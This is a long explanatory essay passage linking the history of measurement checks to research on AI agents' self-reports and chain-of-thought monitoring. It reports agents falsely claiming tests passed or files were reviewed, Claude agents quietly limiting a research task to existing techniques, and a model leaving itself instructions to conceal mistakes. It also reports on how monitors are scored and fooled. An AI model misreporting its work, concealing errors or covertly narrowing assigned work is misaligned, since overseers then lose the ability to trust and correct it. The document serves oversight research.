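James Chadwick, a colleague of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, later settled a dispute in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in Rutherford's laboratory and Hans Pettersson's watched screens for faint flashes, which would show that certain elements broke up when bombarded with radiation. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes from silicon and Rutherford's didn't. When Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory, he let the assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched between normal conditions and a setup in which no particles could reach it. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Both sides could accept this result whatever they believed about silicon.

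### The first thermometer

Wood knew where the prism was, and the makers of the microscope grid had the original drawing. People checking the first thermometers had no known answer to compare the readings with. They needed the true temperature to check a thermometer, but they could find it only with a thermometer they already trusted.

The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means "concerning laws". *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name, describes the problem. A scientist wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, that nobody can observe directly. She uses a law, X = f(Y), to infer it from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of liquid. To test the law, she would have to know both X and Y, but the law is her only way of finding X.

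The choice of liquid made a large difference. On thermometers marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, with even divisions between, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26 when a mercury one read 50.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to choose between thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. He assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, so he calculated that equal parts of boiling and freezing water would end up halfway between, at 40 on his scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But on John Dalton's theory of heat, the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and on René-Just Haüy's they were colder. Neither man had to accept the test, because it relied on an assumption they disputed.

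Henri Victor Regnault found a test in the 1840s that needed much less theory. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other in the same circumstances. Chang points out that this "comparability" test still assumes that a real physical quantity has only one value in a given situation. But everyone in the dispute could accept that assumption.

Mercury thermometers failed the test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Regnault's air thermometers did much better. Although he filled them with air at different densities, they differed by only 0.3 degrees even at about 340 degrees.

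An instrument that is unreliable in general can be good enough for one step of an experiment. Regnault had just discredited mercury thermometers, yet he used them in this apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Although this looks circular, any error would hardly have affected the result, because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers agree well with air thermometers at low temperatures.

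Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals. This didn't show that it was correct. When he filled a thermometer with a different gas, it disagreed with the air thermometer by almost three degrees at around 320 degrees. If, for each gas, thermometers filled with it had agreed with each other, consistency couldn't have decided between the gases. Thermodynamics provided further support for the air thermometer. William Thomson worked out an absolute definition of temperature, and *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a paper from later in the century, reports that his experiments with James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with it in practice.

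Even with good thermometers, scientists have to infer temperature from something else, such as the height of the mercury. Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement, calls this the instrument's indication and distinguishes it from the measurement's outcome, which is a claim about the temperature of some object. People infer the outcome from the indication using a model of the instrument, which describes how it works and what else affects it. On Tal's account, calibration consists largely of building and testing this model.

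The exit code 0 in the web shop's log was an indication in this sense. A reader could conclude from it that the shop's tests had passed only by assuming that the command had run the test suite, but it hadn't.

### Shared mistakes

A sceptic can object that agreement between methods proves little, because the methods may share an unnoticed error. This happened with N-rays. According to Citizendium's *N Ray*, dozens of other laboratories confirmed Blondlot's results in 1903 and 1904. They had different staff and apparatus, but they all relied on faint changes in brightness, and the observers knew what they were supposed to see. Similarly, microscopists seriously debated until the 1860s whether the globules they saw in living material were real. The globules were artefacts, and other microscopes with the same flaws would have shown them too.

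Methods that work differently can also lack support. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics preferred other standards, such as the time a hot object took to cool or the expansion of air. NYU quotes Chang, who judged that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other." Nobody had shown that the cooling followed a simple law or that air expanded evenly at such temperatures. Still, this agreement was stronger evidence than the agreement about N-rays, because a mistake about cooling would not normally produce the same wrong number as a mistake about air.

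So the number of methods matters less than whether one mistake could affect them all. Images from two microscopes can both be wrong because the slice was damaged, and two AI models can have the same blind spots. The sceptic is right that no one can list every shared error in advance, but scientists can test for some, as Wood did by changing something without telling the observers. Where no independent method exists, they can relax an assumption, see how much the result changes, and widen the margin of error to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the strategies that Doboszewski and Elder recommend for studying black holes.

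### An agent's tests, in numbers

We can calculate the value of independence with some invented numbers. Suppose an agent skips its tests in 20 per cent of sessions. It reports "tests passed" in 60 per cent of the sessions where it skipped them and in 98 per cent of those where it ran them. An overseer reads this report and wants to know the chance that the agent skipped its tests.

Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior chance of each possibility by the chance of the report if that possibility is true. The chance that the agent skipped its tests is then its share of the total:

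- Skipped and reported a pass: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120
- Ran and reported a pass: 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784
- Chance that it skipped: 0.120 ÷ (0.120 + 0.784) = 0.133, or 13.3%

Next, the overseer asks a second reader to review the session. This reader relies on the agent's report, so it approves 95 per cent of the sessions in which the agent skipped its tests and reported a pass. It approves 98 per cent of those in which the agent ran them. If the second reader approves, the calculation starts from the new figure of 13.3 per cent:

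- Skipped and approved: 0.1327 × 0.95 = 0.1261
- Ran and approved: 0.8673 × 0.98 = 0.8499
- Chance that it skipped: 0.1261 ÷ (0.1261 + 0.8499) = 0.129, or 12.9%

Finally, the overseer looks at a process record that doesn't depend on the report. It wrongly shows a test run in 2 per cent of the sessions in which the agent skipped its tests, and rightly shows one in 98 per cent of those in which it ran them. If the record shows a test run:

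- Skipped, but the record shows a run: 0.1292 × 0.02 = 0.0026
- Ran, and the record shows it: 0.8708 × 0.98 = 0.8534
- Chance that it skipped: 0.0026 ÷ (0.0026 + 0.8534) = 0.003, or 0.3%

The same calculation for 10,000 sessions looks like this:

| Sessions that remain after | Agent skipped its tests | Agent ran its tests | Share skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| The agent reports a pass | 1,200 | 7,840 | 13.3% |
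| The second reader approves | 1,140 | 7,683 | 12.9% |
| The record shows a test run | 23 | 7,530 | 0.3% |

The second reader removes only 60 of the 1,200 sessions with a false report. It approves sessions nearly as often when the agent skipped its tests as when it ran them, so its approval hardly changes the odds that the tests were run. Blondlot's observers were an extreme case, since they reported the same spectrum whether or not the prism was there. The second reader's objections are also unreliable. Besides those 60 sessions, it rejects 157 in which the agent ran its tests, so the agent ran its tests in about 72 per cent of the sessions it rejects.

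A less accurate second reader could have been more useful if it had never seen the report and had worked from other evidence, with errors unrelated to the agent's. If it had been no more accurate than the agent, it would have approved 60 per cent of sessions with skipped tests and 98 per cent of the others. Its approval would then have lowered the chance that tests had been skipped from 13.3 to 8.6 per cent.

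The process record does so well only because its errors are also unrelated to the report's. Its 2 per cent error rate has to hold for the sessions in which the agent skipped its tests and reported a pass. Suppose that in half of those sessions the agent ran its own script, as it did at the web shop, and the record counted this as a test run. The record would then miss 570 of the 1,140 bad sessions rather than 23, and the chance that the agent had skipped its tests would be about 7 per cent. An overseer who had measured the 2 per cent on agents that simply forgot to run their tests would still calculate 0.3 per cent.

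## How much of what an agent did appears in its own report?

The last calculation used an illustrative figure of 60 per cent for how often an agent claims a pass after skipping its tests. Two studies from September 2026 examined real reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a session's log the agent's closing message covers. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents long reading tasks and checked whether those that left files unread admitted it.

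### What the closing message leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while coding agents worked on their projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and more than four-fifths of the sessions come from Anthropic's Claude Code. They took the agent's stated plans, the log of its tool calls and its last message from each session, and treated the last message as the self-report. A language model split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. To compare the three, they sorted every step, call and claim into six types, such as reading a file, writing one or executing a command.

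They call the share of the log that the report leaves out omission. For a log L and a report R:

Om(L, R) = 1 − (actions in L that some claim in R matches) ÷ (all actions in L)

Across 5,115 sessions, reports mentioned an average of 9.4 per cent of the agents' actions. In the median session, the figure was about 5 per cent. The share of actions omitted was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. A sparse report is therefore a poor sign that something went wrong, because agents also write sparse reports after good sessions.

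The formula makes reports look worse than they are, because each claim can match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, which can cover at most 7 per cent of those actions, however informative they are. An agent that writes "I updated the date format in all twelve files" gets credit for only one edit. The study also counts only the last message, although the agents wrote about seven responses per session on average, so a developer who read along would have learned more than the figure suggests.

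The other measure, recoverability, asks how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, under instructions not to add actions that an agent would merely be likely to take. The score compares this list with the log:

F1 = 2 × (actions that match by type) ÷ (length of the list + length of the log)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The average over 5,289 sessions was 0.202, which is the basis for the claim that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log, and the median was 0.143. The score also depends on length, so a list of four correct actions scores only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13 against a log of 59 actions. The score is generous about detail, though, because a reader gets full credit for knowing that the agent read three files without knowing which three.

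### Describing the plan instead of the work

Agents often departed from their plans, abandoning 27.7 per cent of the stated steps on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether an agent that had done so would describe what it did or what it had meant to do. They measured divergence, the distance between a plan P and the log, and repair, which is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log:

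Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

Rep = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. |P| is the number of steps in the plan, and |R| is the number of claims in the report.

Suppose an agent plans to read some code, edit it and run the tests. It reads the code, edits it and reads it again, but doesn't run the tests. It then reports that it fixed the bug and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Both claims in the report fit the plan but only half fit the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

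In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was exactly zero, and 38.7 per cent of scores were positive, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the score rose as the work diverged from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to fit the log better when agents had followed their plans exactly, and to fit the abandoned plan better when agents had departed furthest from it. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed this.

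Some of this pattern is built into the formulas. If every planned step appears in the log in order, any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so repair can't be positive. Repair can rise higher as the log departs further from the plan. For example, a log without any executed commands will fit badly with a plan that includes one and with a report that mentions one. Some correlation would probably appear even if agents wrote their reports without regard to their plans. Scoring each session against a report from a different session would show how much. Until someone does this, the drift towards the plan is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

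The six types are also too coarse to catch some misleading reports. At the web shop, running `check_cart.py` and running the real test suite would both count as executing a command, so the repair score would show nothing wrong. Individual claims are more revealing. Here are four that a human coder compared with the log:

| The agent's claim | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve actions, in which every command is a text search through test files. No program that runs tests | Unsupported |
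| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check. No command that uploads anything | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Eleven commands inspecting an automated build, then file reads. No command that opens a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) | Unsupported |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts a review comment | Supported |

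Other agents gave numbers, such as "added 62 new tests", that a reader could not check against the log. These examples don't show how common unsupported claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about that because the language model they used to judge the claims disagreed too often with a human.

### Files the agents never opened

Smyth and colleagues could measure false claims more directly because they controlled the task. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five assignments: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a company's server configuration, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next round of work. Each has 100 to 519 files that count towards the score, and all the files for any one assignment fit together in the context window of each proprietary model. The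 instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to mislead.

A file counts as "touched" if a tool call returned at least one line unique to it. The agent could have opened the file or found the line through a search, but seeing the file's name in a list was not enough. This rule favours the agents, since a single line is enough to count the whole file as touched. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 per cent still covered less than half of the lines.

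Twelve models attempted each task twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. A language model then compared each final report with the list of untouched files and sorted the runs as follows:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% |

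Coverage was incomplete in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9 per cent. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if the agent claimed a full review or did not mention the gap, and 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs ended in such a report. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. When Opus 5's coverage was incomplete, it always either disclosed the gap or falsely claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but did not mention the gap in about two-thirds of its incomplete runs.

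These counts let us redo the earlier calculation with real data. Before reading the report, an overseer would put the chance of an incomplete review at 67.9 per cent. If the agent claims to have reviewed everything, the chance is still about 53 per cent, assuming that all 366 complete runs ended in the same claim, because 409 of the 775 claims would be false. It would be higher if some of the agents that touched every file didn't say so.

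Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files, including a fraud alarm that triggered no response and a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of these defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4 per cent. The agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't fully read the evidence, not because they made false claims. They reported 83.2 per cent of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 1.8 per cent of the others. Agents that admitted to gaps in their review missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their readers knew that the files still needed checking.

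Even an agent that reads a file may describe it wrongly. When Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single flawed proof, it approved the proof in some runs. In those runs, it restated the flawed step in a corrected form without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. Bruner and Postman's students may have done something similar when they called a black three of hearts a three of spades.

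The rates apply to long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for a request to fix one bug. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against it, but Opus 5 still had the lowest rate of misleading reports.

### More helpers, fewer admissions

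If agents leave files unread because the work is long, sharing the work might help. Some agents can delegate parts of a task to helper agents, called subagents. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues required delegation in half and prohibited it in the other half.

| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
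| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 | 183 |
| Incomplete reviews with an admission | 66 | 12 |

Delegation made the reviews better and cut the number of misleading reports by a third. But among reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. The rise came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were above 90 per cent with or without delegation. Delegation is the better choice for a user who wants a thorough review, but they shouldn't expect a warning if the review is incomplete.

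The experiment doesn't show why the admissions nearly disappeared. An agent working alone may know when it has stopped a review early and say so. Subagents may finish those reviews, in which case the remaining gaps could be ones that the lead agent doesn't know about. The lead agent may have only the subagents' reports to go on, and the user then receives a summary of their summaries. Smyth and colleagues quote a document in which Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

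### Other ways to catch a false report

An overseer can compare a report with the environment's end state as well as with a log. In *From confident closing to silent failure*, Laksh Advani (2026) looked for what he calls false success, which Smyth and colleagues describe as a claim of completion that the environment's end state contradicts. The two comparisons can give different results. If the web shop's discount is fixed but the test suite never ran, "the bug is fixed" is true and "all tests pass" is misleading. An agent may also follow every step of a flight booking and describe each one truthfully, yet leave no reservation behind.

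Agents also give inaccurate reports outside designed tests. In *How coding agents fail their users*, Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which an agent's conduct departed from what the developer wanted. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 per cent of those episodes. This is a share of the episodes, so it doesn't measure how often reports are wrong. Most of the episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no lasting damage. When a session shows that the problem was resolved, this usually happened after the developer explicitly corrected the agent. Developers can correct only the problems they notice, so some false reports may have left no trace in the conversation.

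### The notebook nobody read

Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* describes a research project whose overseers made mistakes even though nothing they were told was plainly false. The fullest commentary on the case, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, explains that several Claude agents were looking for training data that seems harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and instead followed the project through the scores, the datasets and summaries.

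One agent became uneasy about searching for ways around safety monitoring. It recognised the work as legitimate research, but decided to refine only existing techniques and wrote this decision in the notebook. Later agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook, and found that other agents had followed the first one in refusing to look for new techniques.

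The agents wrote the notebook themselves, so judged by authorship it was no better than a summary. It was more useful because they wrote it for each other, and the entry recorded a decision that the scores couldn't show. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI incidents by criminologists, classes the agents' conduct as covert. That seems harsh, since the researchers could open the file at any time, but it fairly describes what they saw on their usual screens. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) guesses that the process failed, not the model's alignment. He argues that a model that is going to refuse needs to be free to say so openly.

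### Must every summary leave things out?

A defender of the agents can reply that a summary is supposed to leave things out, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich agree that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. This makes their 9.4 per cent figure much less worrying. Their formula gives every action equal weight, whether the agent read a file or deleted a folder. Readers don't need to hear about each of forty file reads, and an agent that mentions one action in eleven may have chosen the right one. About 0.3 per cent of the tool calls in their data matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as recursive deletions. A report that mentioned only those would be worth reading even though it would score very badly on omission.

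The same reply fails for OverclaimBench. "I read 60 of the 100 files" is a short sentence, the instructions had asked about scope, and agents disclosed the gap in 152 runs. The reply also fails for the notebook, where one line in the summary would have been enough to report the change of goal. An omission matters when the missing fact would have changed what the reader did next, which has little to do with length. An overseer can reduce the problem by naming in advance the facts that every report must include, such as which files the agent didn't open and which tests it didn't run.

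Naming the facts doesn't make the answers true, however. "All tests pass" is false if no tests ran, and an overseer can discover this by comparing the claim with evidence from elsewhere, without judging the agent's motives. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave motives out of their definition of overclaiming, under which a report overclaims if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich likewise think that an agent that makes an unsupported claim may well have believed it.

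Training could lead a model to make false reports without any plan to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders in training, whether people or programs, may reward a convincing report because they can't tell whether the model did the work. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then have had no false reports to penalise, and they would appear only on longer tasks. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation. After OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its actions, the company trained a later model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released after that, still misled in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

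Some incidents are harder to explain as honest mistakes. *Deviant Machines* describes an OpenAI model that couldn't get the county earnings data it needed. It supplied nine values anyway and falsely claimed to have transcribed them from a website's chart, even though its own failed attempts were in the record.

The clearest sign of intent appeared in notes that a model wrote to itself. When a session grows too long, a model may summarize the work so far and continue from the summary. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of these summaries contained instructions to conceal mistakes, and the model often followed them. One summary proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked", so asking might have worked in that case if the overseer had known what to ask about. A monitor that covered a fifth of the samples caught the practice six weeks later. OpenAI hypothesizes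 that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards, so even here the cause may have been ordinary training pressure. But a model that leaves itself instructions to conceal something poses a different problem for an overseer than one that loses track of which files it has read.

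## Is a model's written reasoning a record of its thinking or an account of it?

OpenAI could find those instructions to conceal mistakes because the model had written them where it would read them again. A model also reads its own chain of thought as it writes it, since each new word depends partly on the words already there. This suggests that the chain of thought is part of the computation, so reading it is like watching someone do long division on paper. But the model may also be describing its work there, with the same kind of gaps as in a closing report.

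### Working memory in words

The case for treating the text as part of the computation rests on how language models work. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a fixed number of layers, only from lower to higher. A single pass therefore can't finish a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. The model has to write down an intermediate result, which enters the bottom layer as input for the next pass.

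*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and many others, calls a model's written reasoning working memory. It argues that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through that text. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would take a lot of planning, so a model would probably have to write some of the plan down.

The argument applies only to long problems. The model can solve a short problem without writing out its reasoning, so an overseer has to rely on the model's tendency to write it out anyway. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this tendency as a less robust basis for monitoring, although it can still expose misconduct that would otherwise go unnoticed.

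Training provides another reason to take the text seriously. Developers train reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, by rewarding good final answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that this favours reasoning that helps the model reach them. As long as nobody grades the reasoning itself, training does not reward the model for making it look good.

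### Explanations that left out the cause

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning records its thinking. They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A) to the new question, even when it was wrong. Their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for choosing (A) and almost never mentioned the pattern.

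The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut it short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text. The answer changed often on some tasks and rarely on others, and larger models tended to depend on the text less.

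Both studies examined faithfulness, or how far a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. They show that a chain of thought is not always a complete record. They don't refute the working-memory argument, under which a model can ignore its own text on a question it could answer in one pass. They also tested models that reasoned in writing because a prompt told them to think step by step. OpenAI notes that such reasoning had to follow the same rules as any other reply, whereas developers train newer models to use the chain of thought as a private workspace.

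By 2025 many researchers had settled on a cautious middle position. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* called monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but, like every other known method of oversight, imperfect. It also warned that the opportunity to monitor this reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

### Testing the monitor instead of the text

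An overseer may not need to know whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study OpenAI published in December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that monitorability is what matters for most practical purposes. They define it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is doing harm. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a monitor that can't read French will learn nothing from faithful reasoning written in French.

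To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer in each case. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test to get it:

- **Intervention tests** change one thing in the model's input, such as adding a hint to a question, and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to say whether the hint influenced the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with few routes to the answer. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres in a laboratory before it decays. Experts listed three valid routes, all of which use the theory of relativity. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly took one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text.
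- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that researchers can identify from the result. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated.

The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property. TNR, the true negative rate, is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack the property. A monitor that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Simple accuracy would be misleading here because it changes with how often a model misbehaves, even if the monitor is equally good at detecting misbehavior.

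Process tests measure only the first rate, since a model with a wrong answer may have used a valid method and made an arithmetic error. Intervention tests need another adjustment, because nobody can tell which answers a hint changed. Suppose a model guesses the hinted option 25 per cent of the time without the hint and picks it 85 per cent of the time with the hint. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it accounts for at least 60 ÷ 85, or 71 per cent, of the hinted answers. The monitor scores 100 per cent on TPR if it reports an influence in at least 71 per cent of the hinted answers, and proportionally less if it reports fewer.

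Guan and colleagues told the monitor that there had been a hint even when there hadn't. The monitor could therefore tell the cases with a hint from those without one only by what the model had produced. Robert Wood tested Blondlot's observers in much the same way when he removed the prism without telling them.

### Actions, reasoning or everything

The monitor, usually OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, saw only the agent's actions (the tool calls, their results and the final answer), only its chain of thought, or everything. Monitors that saw only actions got middling scores. Those that saw only the chain of thought did significantly better, and those that saw everything generally did best.

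Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor. A developer can use this by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power, which Guan and colleagues call a monitorability tax.

The advantage of reading the reasoning varied between models. Monitors scored lowest on Claude 3.7 Sonnet when they read only its reasoning, yet they did relatively well when they read its actions. Every monitor was an OpenAI model, so the monitors may have been better at reading OpenAI's models. Other researchers can check this, because OpenAI released most of the test data with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

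Seeing more of an agent's output wasn't always an advantage for a monitor. During real training runs, text in an agent's final response fooled OpenAI's monitors in a small number of cases. The text seemed designed to fool the model that graded the agent's answers. A monitor that read only the reasoning would not have seen it.

The reasoning was least dependable when misconduct took little thought. In one set of tests, the tools failed or the information was missing, so the honest response was to admit that the task couldn't be completed. Some models claimed success, sometimes with nothing in their reasoning to reveal that the claim was false. Guan and colleagues explain that a model doesn't need an elaborate plan to say it did something it didn't do. The web shop's agent could have written "All tests pass" without any reasoning about whether to mislead the owner.

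A chain of thought with no sign of deception is weak evidence of honesty when lying would have been easy. An explicit plan to skip the tests is much stronger evidence of a problem. The overseer can check the log to see whether the agent skipped them, without first settling whether the written plan reflects the model's computation.

Follow-up questions provide some evidence that the chain of thought is more than another closing report. After a model had answered, researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" Its earlier reasoning was still in its context, and it reasoned again before replying. Monitors improved when they read the new reasoning, especially if the model had reasoned little the first time, but improved less when they read only the reply. OpenAI calls the results preliminary, but they suggest that models' reasoning contains information missing from their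 replies to the user.

### Useful to a monitor, or true?

A monitor's success doesn't show that the text is a true record. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four properties that people often run together:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Somebody outside the model can read the reasoning |
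| Faithfulness | The reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer |
| Localizability | Researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour |
| Monitorability | A monitor can detect the behaviour better than a simple baseline |

In their first case study, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B, a model whose inner workings researchers can inspect, examine code for security flaws. To see whether its reasoning was connected to its verdicts, they altered the internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while similar changes in random directions altered between 5 and 11. The targeted change also removed the statement that there was a flaw from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained one. These results are some evidence that the written reasoning and the verdict had a common source, but the difference in the number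 of changed verdicts narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the results do not show that any whole chain of thought was faithful.

A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the right answer. It chose the right label only 42 per cent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 per cent. Across DeepSeek-14B and two other models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the material contained enough information to do better than the jury did.

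In one of its mistakes, the jury unanimously accepted an explanation that was coherent but technically wrong. DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a C program reserve too little memory and then copy too much into it. In C, a null character marks the end of a piece of text, so the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A developer who blamed such failures on unfaithful reasoning might train models to explain themselves at greater length, when the real problem was a weak monitor.

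The second study produced the opposite combination. The same model answered 398 factual questions, some with a note that an authority endorsed a wrong option. In 48 cases, it answered correctly without the note but chose the endorsed option with it. For example, it answered that a text by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages, but switched to "the reconstruction of trade routes" when the question mentioned a Stanford professor who favoured that option.

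A monitor correctly sorted all 22 selected cases into changed and unchanged answers, but comparing the final answers with the right ones would have worked equally well, without reading the reasoning. The reasoning mentioned the authority in 73 per cent of the selected cases. However, seven attempts to find a compact part of the model responsible for the change in answers all failed, and nobody could establish whether the mentions reflected how the note had influenced the answer.

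The two studies show that testing whether a text is faithful does not settle whether a monitor can use it, and vice versa, though neither contains a proven example of a faithful text that no monitor could use or of a false text that was useful to one. Li and colleagues therefore want anyone making a claim about oversight to state which links between the model, its reasoning, its answer and the monitor have been tested and which are assumed. They imagine a university that audits a tutoring assistant on the basis of the second study. The university could use the monitor in similar cases to flag answers that an authority had swayed, but it could not show students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

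Better monitors probably would have caught the mistake about null characters. But a better monitor could succeed by looking at the answer alone, so its success wouldn't make the written reasoning faithful. If monitors become better than human experts, agreement with human judgments will no longer show that the monitors are right. Researchers would have to check the monitors' judgments another way, for example by running the attack that the model claims is possible.

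### Raw reasoning and summaries

Most outsiders can't repeat such tests on the leading commercial models because they get only summaries of the models' reasoning. Guan and colleagues left the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and the Claude 4 models out of their comparison for this reason. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's customers can see how many tokens of reasoning a model produced but not the tokens themselves.

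Li and colleagues explain that a summary of a model's raw reasoning may remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor needs to judge how sure the model was. It can also add claims or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. At the web shop, the raw text might have read, "The shop's test suite needs a database I can't reach. A quick script will have to do." A fair-sounding summary might be, "Testing the discount fix." This omits the problem with the test suite, which would have prompted the owner to check the tests. It is not yet known how often summaries lose something this important, and Li and colleagues leave the question to future work.

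Companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold the raw reasoning text. Competitors can use it for distillation, or training one model on another's output. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes the company's defences. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that models trained on exact reasoning became better at coding and defensive security than models trained on summaries, so the summaries had left out something useful, at least for training.

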